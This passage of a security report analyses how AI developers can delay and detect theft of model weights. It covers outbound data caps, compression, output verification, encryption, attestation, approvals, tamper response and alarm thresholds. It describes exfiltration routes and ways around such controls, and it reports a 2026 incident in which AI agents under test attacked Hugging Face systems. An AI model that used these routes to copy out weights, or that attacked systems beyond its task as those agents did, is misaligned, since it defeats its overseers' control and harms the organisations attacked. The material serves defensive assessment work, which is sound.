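Some legitimate transfers are as large as a theft of the weights. Developers copy backups between buildings, and during training they save checkpoints, which are complete copies of the weights at one moment. If staff can lift the cap for these jobs, an attacker may be able to lift it too, or wait until staff do. Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" among the next steps for its security controls generally. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* allows no such exception on the network and requires anything too large for the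 enclave's cap to travel on encrypted physical media. A site that keeps network exceptions should give each one its own row in the route list, with the transfer time calculated at the higher rate the exception allows.

Then there is the period over which the defender counts. A service's traffic rises and falls, so engineers often let a site save unused allowance for busy hours. An attacker can spend the savings too:

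Minimum transfer time = (file size − saved allowance) ÷ permitted rate

With a cap of 83 GB a day and one full day's allowance saved up, an attacker could send 83 GB almost at once and the remaining 42 GB over the next 12 hours, finishing in about 12 hours rather than the 36 the defender had planned on. A daily cap that resets at midnight can be even worse. On a 10 Gbit/s line, the attacker could send 83 GB just before midnight and the rest just after, finishing in 100 seconds. Limiting the speed itself, or capping the total over a moving 24-hour window with a limit on bursts, avoids this problem.

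A lifetime budget counts all data sent out since the weights were created. As long as the total stays below the size of the smallest usable copy, nobody can have taken the whole model over the monitored links. This is the only one of these limits that an attacker can't get around by taking the data slowly. But if the smallest usable copy is 125 GB, a site sending out 83 GB a day would use up the budget in 36 hours.

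### Services that have to send out a lot of data

The main objection to limiting outgoing data is that developers sell access to their models, which requires sending data out. If a service has to send 800 GB a day and its model's weights fill 1,000 GB, a cap high enough for the service would also let the weights be sent out in 1.25 days. That volume is realistic. Greenblatt cites a claim by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company generated around 100 billion words a day, which at six bytes a word is 600 GB. In the running example, sending the 2 TB file at 800 GB a day would take 2.5 days, and sending the 125 GB file would take under 4 hours.

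The attacker would have to take over nearly all of the traffic to achieve those times. Greenblatt thinks this would be hard to sustain, since real users would notice their answers getting worse. He is probably right about a theft that takes weeks, but four hours of poor answers might be mistaken for an outage.

Spreading the service across several sites partly solves this problem. If ten sites each send 80 GB a day, instead of one site sending 800 GB, each can have its own lower cap, and an attacker with access to only one site needs ten times as long to steal the weights. This advantage disappears if the same stolen account gives access to all ten sites.

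Developers can also send less data out. The user already has the question, so only the answer needs to leave. Developers can keep a model's reasoning inside the data center and, when the model drafts several answers, send only the selected one. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* also suggests combining results before they leave and moving the systems that need the most data inside the enclave. Greenblatt proposes giving researchers machines next to the data center, with a separate data limit, so that large experiments don't add traffic to the outside connection.

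Developers can greatly compress the text that has to leave. In Greenblatt's scheme, a weaker model runs both inside and outside the protected environment. When that model can predict the next word, the sender transmits very little, and the outside copy fills in the word. The limit on outgoing data doesn't protect the weaker model, so the developer must be able to tolerate its theft.

Rinberg and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, tested how far chatbot text can be compressed. On real conversations with chatbots, a small open model compressed the text to 0.18 of its original size without losing a word. Extra training on the topic of the conversation lowered the ratio to 0.09. On competition mathematics, having a large model shorten its answers before compression brought the ratio to between 0.03 and 0.04, though the user then reads the shortened version.

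Their most extreme method sends only ten yes-or-no answers. A small model attempts a problem and asks ten questions about its own solution, and a large model answers them. This cuts the transmitted data to between 0.06% and 0.4% of a full response. The method fixed 23% to 72% of the problems that the small model had failed and the large one could solve on easier tests, and 7% to 38% on harder ones. The 72% figure comes from 12 problems.

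The large model may have contributed little to this result. When the small model answered its own questions, it fixed 29% of the algebra problems, compared with 28% with the large model's help, and on one hard mathematics test it did better alone. The large model was also given the correct answer during the main experiment, which it wouldn't have in a real service. For these reasons, a developer shouldn't rely on ten bits to replace an answer.

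The more modest result, compression to about a tenth, is good enough for planning, but it weakens Greenblatt's original estimate. He imagined a future model with 100 TB of weights writing a short book for each of 8 billion people, or 800 trillion tokens in all. At an optimistic 0.1 bits per token, the books would take up 10 TB, a tenth of the size of the weights. Lossless compression to 0.09 of the original size takes roughly 1.4 bits per token, so the books would take up 140 TB, more than the weights. A small experiment in his post got below 1 bit per token, but he thought 0.1 unlikely without further measures. His 100 TB figure for the weights also looks high compared with today's published models. If the weights were only 2 TB, even the optimistic 10 TB of books would be five times their size.

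The two copies of the weaker model must also make exactly the same predictions, and Rinberg and colleagues warn that tiny numerical differences between machines can make the text impossible to decode. Compression helps security only if the developer then lowers the cap, because otherwise a thief can use the space it frees.

Output verification checks that the data leaving a server is the model's output. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, a separate trusted server runs the model again on the same request and compares the result with what the first server sent. The two can differ slightly even when nothing is wrong, so the method measures how large those differences normally are and flags anything larger. Checking takes less computation than generating because the trusted server can process a finished response all at once instead of word by word.

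To avoid the alarm, an attacker must then stay within the innocent differences, which leave very little room for stolen data. On an open model with 30 billion parameters, the largest tested, the method cut the information that could leak to under 0.5%, slowing theft by a factor of more than 200. By the paper's estimate, stealing 1 TB of weights from a data center with about 1 TB of daily traffic would take over 200 days instead of about one.

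The table applies these replies separately to the service that sends 800 GB a day.

| Measure | Data the attacker can send per day | 2 TB | 125 GB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cap alone | 800 GB | 2.5 days | 3.75 hours |
| Ten separate sites, one of them compromised | 80 GB | 25 days | 37.5 hours |
| Text compressed to a tenth and the cap lowered to match | 80 GB | 25 days | 37.5 hours |
| Outputs verified, with 0.5% still able to leak | 4 GB | 500 days | 31 days |

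Verification does best by a wide margin, but nobody has shown that the 0.5% holds for a frontier model. The paper also gives inconsistent false alarm rates, below 1% in its abstract and 0.01% in its list of contributions. In a million checks, those rates would produce up to 10,000 false alarms or 100, and a security team could investigate only the smaller number. The method covers only the model's responses, so it doesn't stop an attacker who has another link out of the building. The gains from compression and verification may also overlap, because both rely on the text being predictable, so multiplying them without a test could overstate the combined gain.

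### Training across several sites

A cap causes the most trouble when a developer trains one model across several sites, because the sites have to exchange updates that can be as large as the weights. Under the 7.7 Mbit/s cap from the earlier example, sending 2 TB from one site to another would take 24 days. Developers who train this way exchange data far more often than once every 24 days.

The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* accepts this drawback. Each Weight Enclave must fit inside one facility, and no network may connect two enclaves directly. The draft states that training across distant sites may be infeasible under these rules or may need very different methods. Its one example, labeled speculative, is reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) in which the sites synchronize once a day by carrying storage media between them. The draft also includes a request for evidence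 on whether long-distance links could ever be secure enough to relax the rule.

Greenblatt suggested training the model in a separate data center with even stricter upload limits, then carrying the finished weights on drives to the site that serves users. Like the SL5 rule, this would send complete copies of the weights out of the building, and upload limits do not slow the theft of a drive.

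## Buying time with encryption and staged access

Encryption and approval rules can delay both the theft of a drive and theft over the network, but the length of the delay can't be calculated with a single division. An analyst first has to determine how each measure affects the attacker's work. A second locked door adds time, removing a network link blocks every route that used it, and encrypting the weights mostly shifts the work from getting the file to getting the key.

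### Encryption at rest, in transit and in use

Encryption turns a file into ciphertext, which nobody can read without a key, a secret number usually 128 or 256 bits long. A developer can encrypt weights at rest (on a drive), in transit (on a cable) and in use (while a chip computes with them).

Encrypting stored weights protects them if a drive is stolen, as long as the key is kept elsewhere, and encrypting them in transit protects against someone tapping the cable. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* calls for encryption even on the short links between accelerators, the specialized chips that run AI models. Links between buildings need two encryption devices from different suppliers, one after the other, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic.

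Weights are hardest to protect while in use, because the chip needs them unencrypted to compute with them. Methods for computing on encrypted numbers aren't yet mature enough for AI models at scale, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (Pattern Labs and Anthropic, 2025). Every site that runs a model therefore has to decrypt the weights somewhere, and the key has to be sent there.

A 128-bit encryption key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and a machine that tested a billion billion of them per second would take about 11 trillion years to try them all. No attacker would attempt this, so the route table should have a row for stealing the key rather than one for guessing it.

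### What the key adds to a route

Stealing weights over a network is slow because the files are large, but a 256-bit key is only 32 bytes. Even under the tightest cap in the earlier examples, 16 kilobits per second, an attacker could send the key out of the building in less than a fiftieth of a second.

Developers can make the key harder to take by keeping it in a key management service, a system that uses the key on request without releasing it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that decrypting the weights then requires permission to use the service rather than knowledge of the key. Anyone who can edit the list of permissions can decrypt the weights, so an attacker who takes over the right administrator's account may need only minutes. The analyst should time the permission change and any approval it requires.

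An attacker can also copy the encrypted weights now and wait for a way to decrypt them, an approach known as "harvest now, decrypt later". Decryption may become possible through a break-in at the key service, a mathematical advance or a quantum computer. The order in which the attacker steals the ciphertext and the key greatly affects how long defenders have to respond. Suppose the site caps outgoing data at 7.7 Mbit/s and the only alarm sounds when the attacker gets the key. Defenders can use the transfer time to respond if the attacker takes the key first, but if the attacker copies the ciphertext first, the alarm sounds after the copy has left the site.

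| What the attacker does | Work left when the alarm sounds |
| --- | --- |
| Gets the key, then copies the 2 TB ciphertext | 24 days |
| Gets the key, decrypts and compresses the weights inside, then sends 125 GB | 36 hours, plus the compression |
| Copies the ciphertext unnoticed over several months, then gets the key | Almost none |

The figure in the first row is 24 days because good ciphertext looks random and can't be compressed, so a thief who can't decrypt the weights inside the site has to send the full file. If the site also stores an encrypted 0.5 TB version, the figure falls to 6 days. But an attacker who has studied the site will prefer the order in the third row, where encryption adds no time after the alarm. An assessment that lists only the order in the first row will therefore include 24 days of delay that the attacker can avoid.

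In the third case, the defender gets an extra chance to respond if someone notices the ciphertext leaving. Staff can encrypt the original with a new key and destroy every copy of the old key, including backups. If they finish before the attacker reaches the old key, the attacker can't decrypt the stolen file without a breakthrough in codebreaking. The analyst can time this response in a drill, using a test file and a test key.

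MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design in which confidential data may not leave the monitored facility, "not even in encrypted form". A developer that moves weights between sites can't follow that rule, so it should include encrypted copies when it lists where its weights are.

For particularly risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic also suggest keeping the key service offline until the system needs to decrypt the weights. This helps if an alarm sounds while the service is offline, because staff can leave it disconnected and block the route. An attacker who goes unnoticed can wait for the next connection. The assessor should enter a block for the offline hours and no delay for the rest.

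### Confidential computing, step by step

Confidential computing protects weights while they are in use. The chip sets aside a trusted execution environment, an area of computing and memory that the rest of the machine can't read, even with full control of the operating system. Before the key service releases a key to it, the hardware has to prove which software is running inside. This proof is called attestation. In the design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, the process runs as follows:

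1. The developer encrypts the weights and puts only the ciphertext in ordinary storage.
2. As the trusted environment starts, the hardware computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded.
3. The hardware signs a document containing the fingerprint and a temporary public key. Anyone can use that public key to encrypt a message, but only this environment can open it.
4. The key service checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with those of approved software.
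5. If both checks pass, the service encrypts the weights' key with the temporary public key and sends it back.
6. The environment recovers the key and decrypts the weights inside its protected memory.

The chipmaker NVIDIA proposes the same sequence for developers who run their models on a customer's premises.

An attacker who controls the server but can't break the trusted environment gets only ciphertext. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* explains that stealing the weights requires breaking the same protections that keep users' questions private. Many attackers can't do that, so the analyst can mark the route as blocked for them.

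The delay is harder to estimate for stronger attackers. They could spend a year studying the same model of chip in their own laboratory, find a flaw, and then exploit it at the site in seconds. The year of research gives the defender no time to respond, because it happens before any alarm. Unless the site has evidence that the attack would take longer, the safe entry for a capable state is zero minutes, with a separate estimate of how likely the state is to know of such a flaw.

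### Where the hardware protection stops

According to the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, memory isolation and code checks in NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators depend on a trusted environment in the server's main processor, not on the accelerator itself. An attacker who breaks the main processor's protection may therefore get past the accelerator's as well. The draft standard calls for accelerators that can deny the host machine access independently, and says chipmakers need years to add such features.

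It also notes that commercial threat models, the manufacturers' lists of attacks they design against, exclude physical attacks. RAND's 2024 report, however, recommended that trusted environments at SL4 and SL5 include protection against them. An assessor therefore can't cite the manufacturer's assurances as evidence that the hardware would withstand an attacker who has opened the server.

Researchers have already published memory attacks on accelerators that damage a model's accuracy. Guo and Tomlinson warn that memory left uncleared between jobs could expose one customer's data to the next.

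Approved software can also leak the weights. The SL5 draft describes attacks that combine several permitted operations, each harmless alone, to get data out. It suggests having the chip enforce an approved order of operations, or bundling operations into larger units that the developer has checked as a whole. Existing products lack such protection, according to the draft.

Old software causes a similar problem. If the developer retires a version because of a security flaw but leaves its fingerprint on the approved list, an attacker can start the flawed version and receive the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call the results potentially "devastating". An assessor can check for this by asking the key service to approve a retired version.

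The trusted environment protects only the copy inside it. If the developer trains the model on ordinary servers, a readable copy exists before encryption starts. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend destroying that copy once the encrypted one is ready, or training inside a trusted environment. If a readable backup survives, it should be analyzed as a separate theft route, because encryption does not delay its theft.

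### Approvals, split keys and waiting periods

Staged access requires a person to pass several separate approvals or waiting periods before reaching the weights. Under Anthropic's two-party control, an employee who wants access must authenticate with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's authorization at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically. Anthropic says this makes a single compromised account less likely to expose the weights, but it doesn't publish how long approvals take or how long permissions last.

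Requiring a second person's approval adds some delay, but is more valuable as a chance to detect the theft. If the site's records show that half of all approvals take more than 40 minutes but the fastest took 2, the analyst should enter 2 minutes as the delay, because an attacker can choose a busy moment or a colleague who approves without reading. The site can measure how often approvers refuse by sending test requests with weak reasons. A refusal counts as detection only if the approver also reports it.

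Automatic expiry adds delay only where the site prevents attackers from copying the weights to another machine inside the data center. If permission lasts 4 hours and sending out the weights takes 36, an attacker who can't make such a copy needs nine approvals. Otherwise, the attacker could copy all 2 TB in 27 minutes at 10 Gbit/s and send it out from the other machine after the permission has expired.

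A split key goes further by giving two people separate parts, neither of which can decrypt the weights alone. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* offers this as one way to enforce dual authorization, and wants at least one of the two to come from its most thoroughly vetted group of staff. An attacker can collect the parts months apart, so only the work of getting the last one counts after an alarm. If one administrator's account can reach both parts, the split adds nothing. (Someone who already holds a valid approval also skips much of this work.)

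A waiting period is the easiest delay to measure, because the system enforces a fixed time. Suppose access opens 24 hours after approval, and staff need 12 hours to investigate and cancel a suspicious request. If they start 2 hours after approval, they have 22 hours left and can stop it. If they don't start until hour 14, access opens 2 hours before they finish. The site could avoid this by canceling first and investigating afterwards, which would delay an honest employee by a day. If nobody reviews the request, the attacker gets access after 24 hours.

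An emergency override shortens the delay for any attacker who can trigger it. If a 24-hour waiting period has a 10-minute override, that attacker has to wait only 10 minutes.

Under the SL5 draft, the Weight Enclaves run only code that has passed testing and carries a valid digital signature, and nobody may write or try out code interactively inside them. An attacker therefore has to get harmful code through review, take over the system that builds the software, or steal the signing key. Review may take days, but reviewers will handle the attacker's code like any other change. Review adds delay after detection only if staff can freeze releases once they are suspicious.

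Isolating the enclaves from other networks gives an attacker another boundary to cross. The added delay depends on how different the two sides are, because an attacker who can use the same account or flaw on both may cross in minutes.

| Measure | Time an assessor may enter | Evidence for the entry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two-party authorization | Minutes: the fastest approval on record | Request logs and unannounced test requests |
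| Split key | Minutes to hours: time to get the last part, including any travel | Timed drills, and a check that no account reaches both parts |
| Waiting period | Hours: what remains of the period when someone questions the request, or the override time if shorter | The system's settings, tests of every override, and records of how soon staff review requests |
| Signed code only | Zero, unless staff can stop releases after an alarm | Attempts by a test team to get harmless marked code approved |
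| Separate enclaves | Hours: the fastest crossing by a skilled test team | Repeated intrusion tests, including tests with stolen accounts |

The SL5 draft gives no delay times for any of these measures, so the entries have to come from the site's own records or tests. A test team has less time and money than a state, so even its fastest time may be slower than a real attacker's. If a site has no records or tests, an assessor can defend only an entry of zero.

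### When the thief takes the hardware

In the invented example from the route list, physical removal takes only 17 minutes because one drive can hold the whole 2 TB model. If the alarm sounds once the thief is inside the building, 12 of those minutes remain. A locked rack that takes 4 minutes to open and an exit that takes 3 minutes to force would raise the time remaining to 19 minutes.

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* requires a vestibule at every entrance and exit of its protected areas, a small space between two interlocked doors with sensors that detect a second person following the first. The doors on the way out are especially useful because the thief normally reaches them after the alarm. The analyst should find out whether they unlock during a fire alarm or a power cut, and time the exit under those conditions too. The draft also requires two authorized people in the protected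 areas at all times, which gives the defender a witness but doesn't slow an armed group.

The draft requires shielded racks around systems that process the weights, but it specifies only how well the racks block radio signals, not how well they resist tools. An assessor can't infer minutes of delay from that, so someone has to attack a sample rack with the tools the assumed thief would carry and time how long it takes to get in. The intelligence-agency rules that the draft borrows allow guards 15 minutes to respond instead of 5 when material is locked in approved containers, but running servers are unlikely to qualify.

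These barriers delay a thief by minutes, but encryption can leave the thief with a drive they can't read. If the key is in another building, someone who gets away with the drive after 17 minutes still has to break into the key service. That requires tasks from a network or insider route, which the analyst should add to the same row as the physical tasks. If the thief already has the key, the theft is complete when the drive leaves the building.

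Theft of a whole server is more worrying, because the machine may hold both the weights and the key. Tamper response is meant to protect against this by erasing the hardware's secrets when sensors detect that someone is opening it. The SL5 draft calls for tamper protection wherever the weights exist in readable form, including the accelerator's computing cores, and lists erasure as one possible response.

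Erasing the key is far quicker than erasing the weights. A drive that writes 5 GB per second needs almost 7 minutes to overwrite 2 TB, and by then the thief in the example would be on the way out. Overwriting a 32-byte key takes a tiny fraction of a second and makes the encrypted file unreadable, if no other copy of the key exists. Any readable weights in the accelerator's memory also need erasing. Cutting the power isn't a reliable substitute, because some attacks read memory just after a machine loses power. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list these attacks among the risks to trusted environments.

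A tamper-responding device detects the attack and erases the secret without waiting for guards. The assessor should ask for laboratory tests that compare the time to erase with the time an attacker needs to reach the secret, and check that the mechanism works without outside power. Sensors that trip too easily can cause outages, so operators may be tempted to turn them off. If the site can't show that tamper response is active, it shouldn't receive credit for it.

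Tamper-evident seals offer much less protection. An inspector can see from a broken seal that someone has opened a machine, but only at the next inspection, perhaps weeks after the theft. MIRI's design doesn't rely on such seals alone and requires guards, access controls and inspections.

Some drives leave the building legitimately. Anthropic lists secure destruction of storage media among its controls, and under the SL5 draft, large transfers between enclaves travel on encrypted drives. For such drives, the analyst should start the route with the thief already holding one outside the site. Any delay then depends on the thief not having the key, so the key should travel separately or stay behind.

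### A data center with one-way links

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) takes blocking much further, proposing purpose-built SL5 facilities for running finished models and protecting them from the most advanced state attackers. The design divides the system into separate parts and controls how data passes between them.

Some of the connections are data diodes, hardware that lets data travel in only one direction. An attacker inside a protected area cannot send anything out through a diode that carries data in. Where parts of the system have to exchange information, the design uses formally verified protocols, meaning that engineers have proved mathematically that the protocols follow their stated rules.

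A diode that blocks the only outgoing path removes a route from the route table instead of adding hours to the route. Rather than run a timed test, an assessor needs to check that the proof covers the relevant property, that the installed equipment matches the proven design, and that no cable bypasses the diode. A diode in each direction can let questions in and answers out, but the outgoing one could still carry stolen data, so it needs its own limit or check.

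The design requires a facility with limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. Fixed software removes many chances to introduce harmful code, though it may also make flaws slower to repair. RAND accepts that these constraints make the design unsuitable for general use and recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It considers the necessary technology proven and available today, but recommends detailed design and prototyping as the next step. Until someone builds and tests a prototype, an assessor can use the design as a model for blocking routes, but not as evidence that an existing site has blocked them.

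## Establishing when the defender's clock starts

Suppose a server logs at 02:00 on Monday that someone is reading the weight files. The attacker then needs 36 hours to send out a 125 GB copy. The security team reads that log once a week, at 10:00 on Friday, which is 68 hours after the transfer finishes. The team therefore can't stop the theft, even though the server recorded it from the start.

### Sensing, confirming and reporting

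A site has detected an attack only when a device or program has sensed something unusual, a person or program has confirmed that it is an attack, and the news has reached someone who can stop it.

The defender's clock starts at the alarm, when a signal reaches a person or program that has to act on it. An unread log entry does not start the clock, so in the example it started on Friday, when someone opened the log.

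Response time should include the time staff take to confirm and report an alarm. Suppose an alarm waits 2 hours in a queue, an analyst spends 1 hour checking it, and the analyst's report takes another 30 minutes to reach the manager who can cut the connection. Cutting it takes 1 hour. The attacker then has four and a half hours after the alarm, though the site may describe this as a one-hour response. An assessor should ask when staff received, opened, confirmed and passed on previous alarms.

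Reporting can also fail because the event has no agreed name. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) finds that existing standards lack a common vocabulary for events such as weight theft, and recommends response plans written specifically for such events. Without such a plan, a night-shift analyst might log a large outbound transfer of a checkpoint as a storage fault and leave it until morning.

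### Signals on each class of route

The table lists signals for the six classes of route. For physical removal, the "transfer" is the walk from the rack to the exit.

| Route | Before the transfer | During the transfer | After the transfer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main network | New software, unusual reads of weight files, failed attestation | Unusual outgoing volume, answers in an unexpected format | Totals in old traffic logs |
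| Management network | Unexpected logins to the controllers, changes to their software | Unusual volume on the management links | Totals in old traffic logs, if the site keeps them |
| Physical removal | Door and motion sensors on the way in, an open rack | A drive that drops offline, sensors on the exit doors | A missing drive at the next stock check |
| Person with legitimate access | An odd access request, unusual reads of weight files | Copying to a portable drive, a search at the exit | A review of access records |
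| Hosting company | Failed attestation, unexplained maintenance | Unusual volume, if the developer can measure it | The company's own door and access records |
| Another site | The same signals as at the main site | The same signals, if that site's staff pass them on | That site's records |

Signals before the transfer are the most useful, because the attacker has not yet copied anything, but they are also harder to confirm. A server reads the whole model every time it restarts, and Guo and Tomlinson report that hardware in the largest AI data centers fails daily, sometimes hourly. Replacement servers there routinely load the weights, and a drive that someone has removed looks much like a broken one. The site can distinguish theft from routine events only by comparing each read with a list of planned restarts, and each missing drive with the technicians' work orders. Guo and Tomlinson recommend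 keeping a history of access to models for spotting anomalies, and call monitoring at the data transfer node essential.

Failed attestation is a particularly timely warning because the key service withholds the key, so the attacker doesn't yet have readable weights. But a legitimate update also fails attestation if nobody has added its fingerprint to the approved list, and staff who see that happen every week may stop investigating failures.

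New software is a clear signal at a site that runs only approved programs, as Anthropic does with its endpoint controls. An attempt to start anything else fails and can raise an alarm. An intruder who uses the administrators' own tools avoids it. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) describes intruders who stayed for more than a year, often by using legitimate passwords and built-in tools. (Mandiant is Google's incident-response business.)

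A monitor that looks for unusual traffic volume can detect a theft only after copying has begun. If it totals traffic hourly, it can't raise an alarm until the hour ends, whereas the 125 GB file would take 100 seconds to leave over an uncapped 10 Gbit/s line. An attacker who controls the server may also be able to switch off its logging.

### Choosing an alarm threshold

A threshold is the level at which a signal becomes an alarm. In a hypothetical example, a service generates images and video on 1,000 servers. Each server's hourly outbound traffic follows a bell curve with a mean of 3 GB and a standard deviation of 1 GB. A thief who adds 2 GB an hour to one server's traffic needs about 62 hours to send out the 125 GB file.

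The monitor checks every server once an hour, which makes 24,000 checks a day. Staff can investigate 40 alarms a day. If there are more, they pick 40 at random.

| Alarm sounds above | False alarms per day | Chance that an hour of theft sets it off | Average wait until staff investigate a real alarm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 GB | 546 | 50% | 28 hours |
| 6 GB | 32 | 16% | 6 hours |
| 7 GB | Fewer than 1 | 2% | 44 hours |

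The middle setting gives the shortest wait because it produces about as many alarms as the staff can handle. At 5 GB, the most sensitive setting, a real alarm sounds after 2 hours on average, but staff investigate only about one alarm in 14. At 7 GB, they investigate every alarm, but usually there are none.

A site can reduce false alarms by combining signals. Suppose on any day one server in 100 has read the weight files outside a planned restart. If the monitor sounds an alarm only when such a server also sends more than 5 GB, the 546 false alarms fall to about 5, provided the two signals are unrelated in normal operation. Staff can then investigate every alarm, and the average wait drops to 2 hours. The gain disappears if the thief reads the weights on one server and sends them from another.

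Extreme hours are more common in real traffic than under a bell curve, so a real monitor would produce more false alarms than the table shows. An assessor can check this by running several weeks of past traffic through the monitor at each threshold and counting the alarms.

### Which machines are easiest to monitor

Brown and colleagues argue that inference servers, the machines that answer users, are easier to monitor than office networks. People in an office browse, install programs and send large files to new places, so almost any pattern of traffic might be innocent. Inference servers only take in requests and send out answers in a consistent format, so a fairly simple inspection of the traffic can pick out anything else.

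Brown and colleagues also point to the main weakness of this argument, which is that the load on these servers varies widely and a thief can hide in the variation. If the invented service's standard deviation were 2 GB instead of 1 GB, the site would have to raise the threshold from 6 GB to 9 GB to keep false alarms at 32 a day. The average wait for a real alarm would then rise from 6 hours to 44 for the same theft. Format checks don't have this problem, but a thief can pass them by hiding the weights inside normal-looking answers.

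The argument is weaker still for training. The Foundation for American Innovation's study covers data centers that train frontier models for a single owner, where most traffic flows between machines within the data center. It warns that monitoring methods used on office networks may be infeasible at the speed of this traffic, and that the networks linking the accelerators have nowhere to inspect it. Guo and Tomlinson also expect the scale and speed of AI data centers to make real-time anomaly detection very difficult.

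These judgments are compatible because they concern different machines. A site that trains and serves models in the same building needs separate detection probabilities for the two. The probability might be high for an unexpected file leaving an inference server, and much lower for an extra copy of a checkpoint moving between training machines. The training cluster's outside connection is still a reasonable place for a monitor, since it carries far less traffic than the connections between those machines.

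### How long discovery takes in other industries

No public figures exist for how quickly AI developers notice an attempt to steal weights. The nearest substitutes come from security companies' records of ordinary intrusions.

Mandiant measures dwell time, the number of days an intruder is inside a network before anyone discovers the intrusion. Across the targeted attacks it investigated in 2025, the median was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days for both espionage and cases involving North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs under false identities.

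Lags this long would require a much lower cap in the running example. With a detection lag of 14 days and a response of 12 hours, the highest safe cap for the 125 GB file is 8.6 GB a day, about a tenth of the 83 GB a day that a 36-hour reaction allowed. With a lag of 122 days, it is about 1 GB a day.

Dwell time starts at the break-in, but the formula for the cap uses the lag from the start of the transfer. If an intruder spends 10 days finding the weights, then starts the transfer, and staff notice on day 14, the lag is 4 days. An assessor can use Mandiant's medians to challenge a site that claims to notice everything within an hour, but shouldn't enter them in the formula as that site's lag.

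The sample is also limited to organizations that hired Mandiant, and their defenses may be worse than a leading AI developer's. It leaves out intrusions that remain undiscovered, which makes discovery look faster than it is. Mandiant sells incident response and benefits if the subject seems urgent, but that is no reason to think it miscounted its own cases.

The same omission affects another of its figures. In 52% of the 2025 investigations, the organization found the first evidence itself. Outsiders reported it in 34%, and the attackers announced themselves in the remaining 14%. An analyst can't use the 52% as a detection probability, because the sample leaves out intrusions that nobody discovered.

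By the time a developer discovers an intrusion, the logs of how it began may have been deleted. In cases involving BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that attackers install on network equipment, intruders stayed for an average of 393 days. Kutscher, who runs Mandiant's consulting business, warns in *M-Trends 2026* (2026) that the usual 90-day limit on keeping logs leaves such victims unable to tell how the intruder got in or how far the intrusion went. A developer in that position couldn't calculate how many bytes of its weights the intruder had taken.

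Figures on attackers' speed come mostly from CrowdStrike, which sells detection software. It measures breakout time, which is how long an intruder takes to get from the first machine to another. For criminal groups in 2025, CrowdStrike (2026) put the average at 29 minutes and the fastest case at 27 seconds. In one intrusion, the attackers began taking data out within four minutes of breaking in. Help Net Security's *Suppliers, logins, and AI tools are all becoming attack paths* (2026) describes another intrusion, from CrowdStrike's later research, in which the attackers began stealing data less than five minutes after taking over an account.

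AI agents may shorten these times further. In a broadcast interview reported in *Agentic adversaries cut attacker intrusion times to minutes* (Nicole, 2026), CrowdStrike's head of intelligence described an agent that ran 1,100 commands in 58 minutes and said that whole intrusions now take minutes. The interview took place at CrowdStrike's own conference, where the broadcaster was a paid media partner, so the examples chosen are unlikely to be typical.

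Even with that discount, the figures are a reason not to assign long times to the early tasks on a network route. In the invented route list, an outsider took 3 days to break in and 5 more to reach the weights. A site has no good reason to assume that a capable attacker will need that long. Transferring the 125 GB file under a 7.7 Mbit/s cap still takes 36 hours, however fast the break-in was.

### Two AI-related cases from 2026

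The dates of these two cases are public, though neither was a theft of weights. From Saturday, July 11, to July 13, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

Hugging Face seems to have noticed the intrusion quickly. SecurityBrief UK reports that it used language models to sort its security signals, and that correlating those signals flagged the intrusion. Tom's Hardware, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports in *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* that the attack ended two days after it was detected. According to Hugging Face's own account, which skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the agents were inside for roughly two and a half days. If these rounded figures are right, Hugging Face took about half a day to notice the attack and another two days to end it. A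 defender with those times and a 7.7 Mbit/s cap would lose the 125 GB file about a day before stopping the transfer.

Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). This suggests that the weekend alarm was slow to reach someone who could act.

OpenAI took longer to recognize its own agents. Hugging Face didn't know who was responsible when it disclosed the attack on July 16, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Willison writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that day to ask whether it had been affected. OpenAI began investigating related activity on its own systems on July 19 and realized on July 20 that the two incidents were the same.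 OpenAI (2026) announced the connection the next day.

Many of the key events leading to the attack took place between July 7 and July 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI therefore connected the attack to its own agents up to 13 days after the first of these events. Its staff had read a public description of the attack by July 16 and took four more days to confirm that OpenAI's agents were responsible.

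The other case involved access to a portal of Medicare, the American public health insurance program, on June 18. OpenAI knew about it in August and reported it to the government on September 10, 12 weeks after the access. If the government alone could have closed the portal, its clock would have started on September 10, even though OpenAI knew in August.

### Why forensic watermarks come too late

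A developer may also learn of a theft when somebody finds the model running elsewhere. Brown and colleagues tested a forensic watermark, a hidden label in the weights that could show which copy was stolen. The label holds 128 bits, enough to record the time and the data center or server, and is spread over many weights in a single layer. Adding it takes a tenth of a second on one accelerator, so a developer could give every server its own label and renew it often.

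The developer needs the stolen weights to read the watermark. By then the theft is complete, and even an instant response is too late to stop it. A thief who runs the model privately may never give anyone a chance to check for the watermark. A watermark therefore doesn't increase the probability of interruption and shouldn't appear in the route list as a detection measure.

The label can still help the investigation. If it dates the copy to March and the theft was discovered in July, the site learns that its detection lag was at least three months.

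The label may not survive if a careful thief compresses the stolen model and then rebuilds it. Brown and colleagues read the label without error after retraining the model on 1.2 million tokens, but restoring one of their heavily compressed models took 1 billion tokens, more than 800 times as many. Their retraining test is therefore weak evidence that the label would survive that process.

### Evidence for a detection probability

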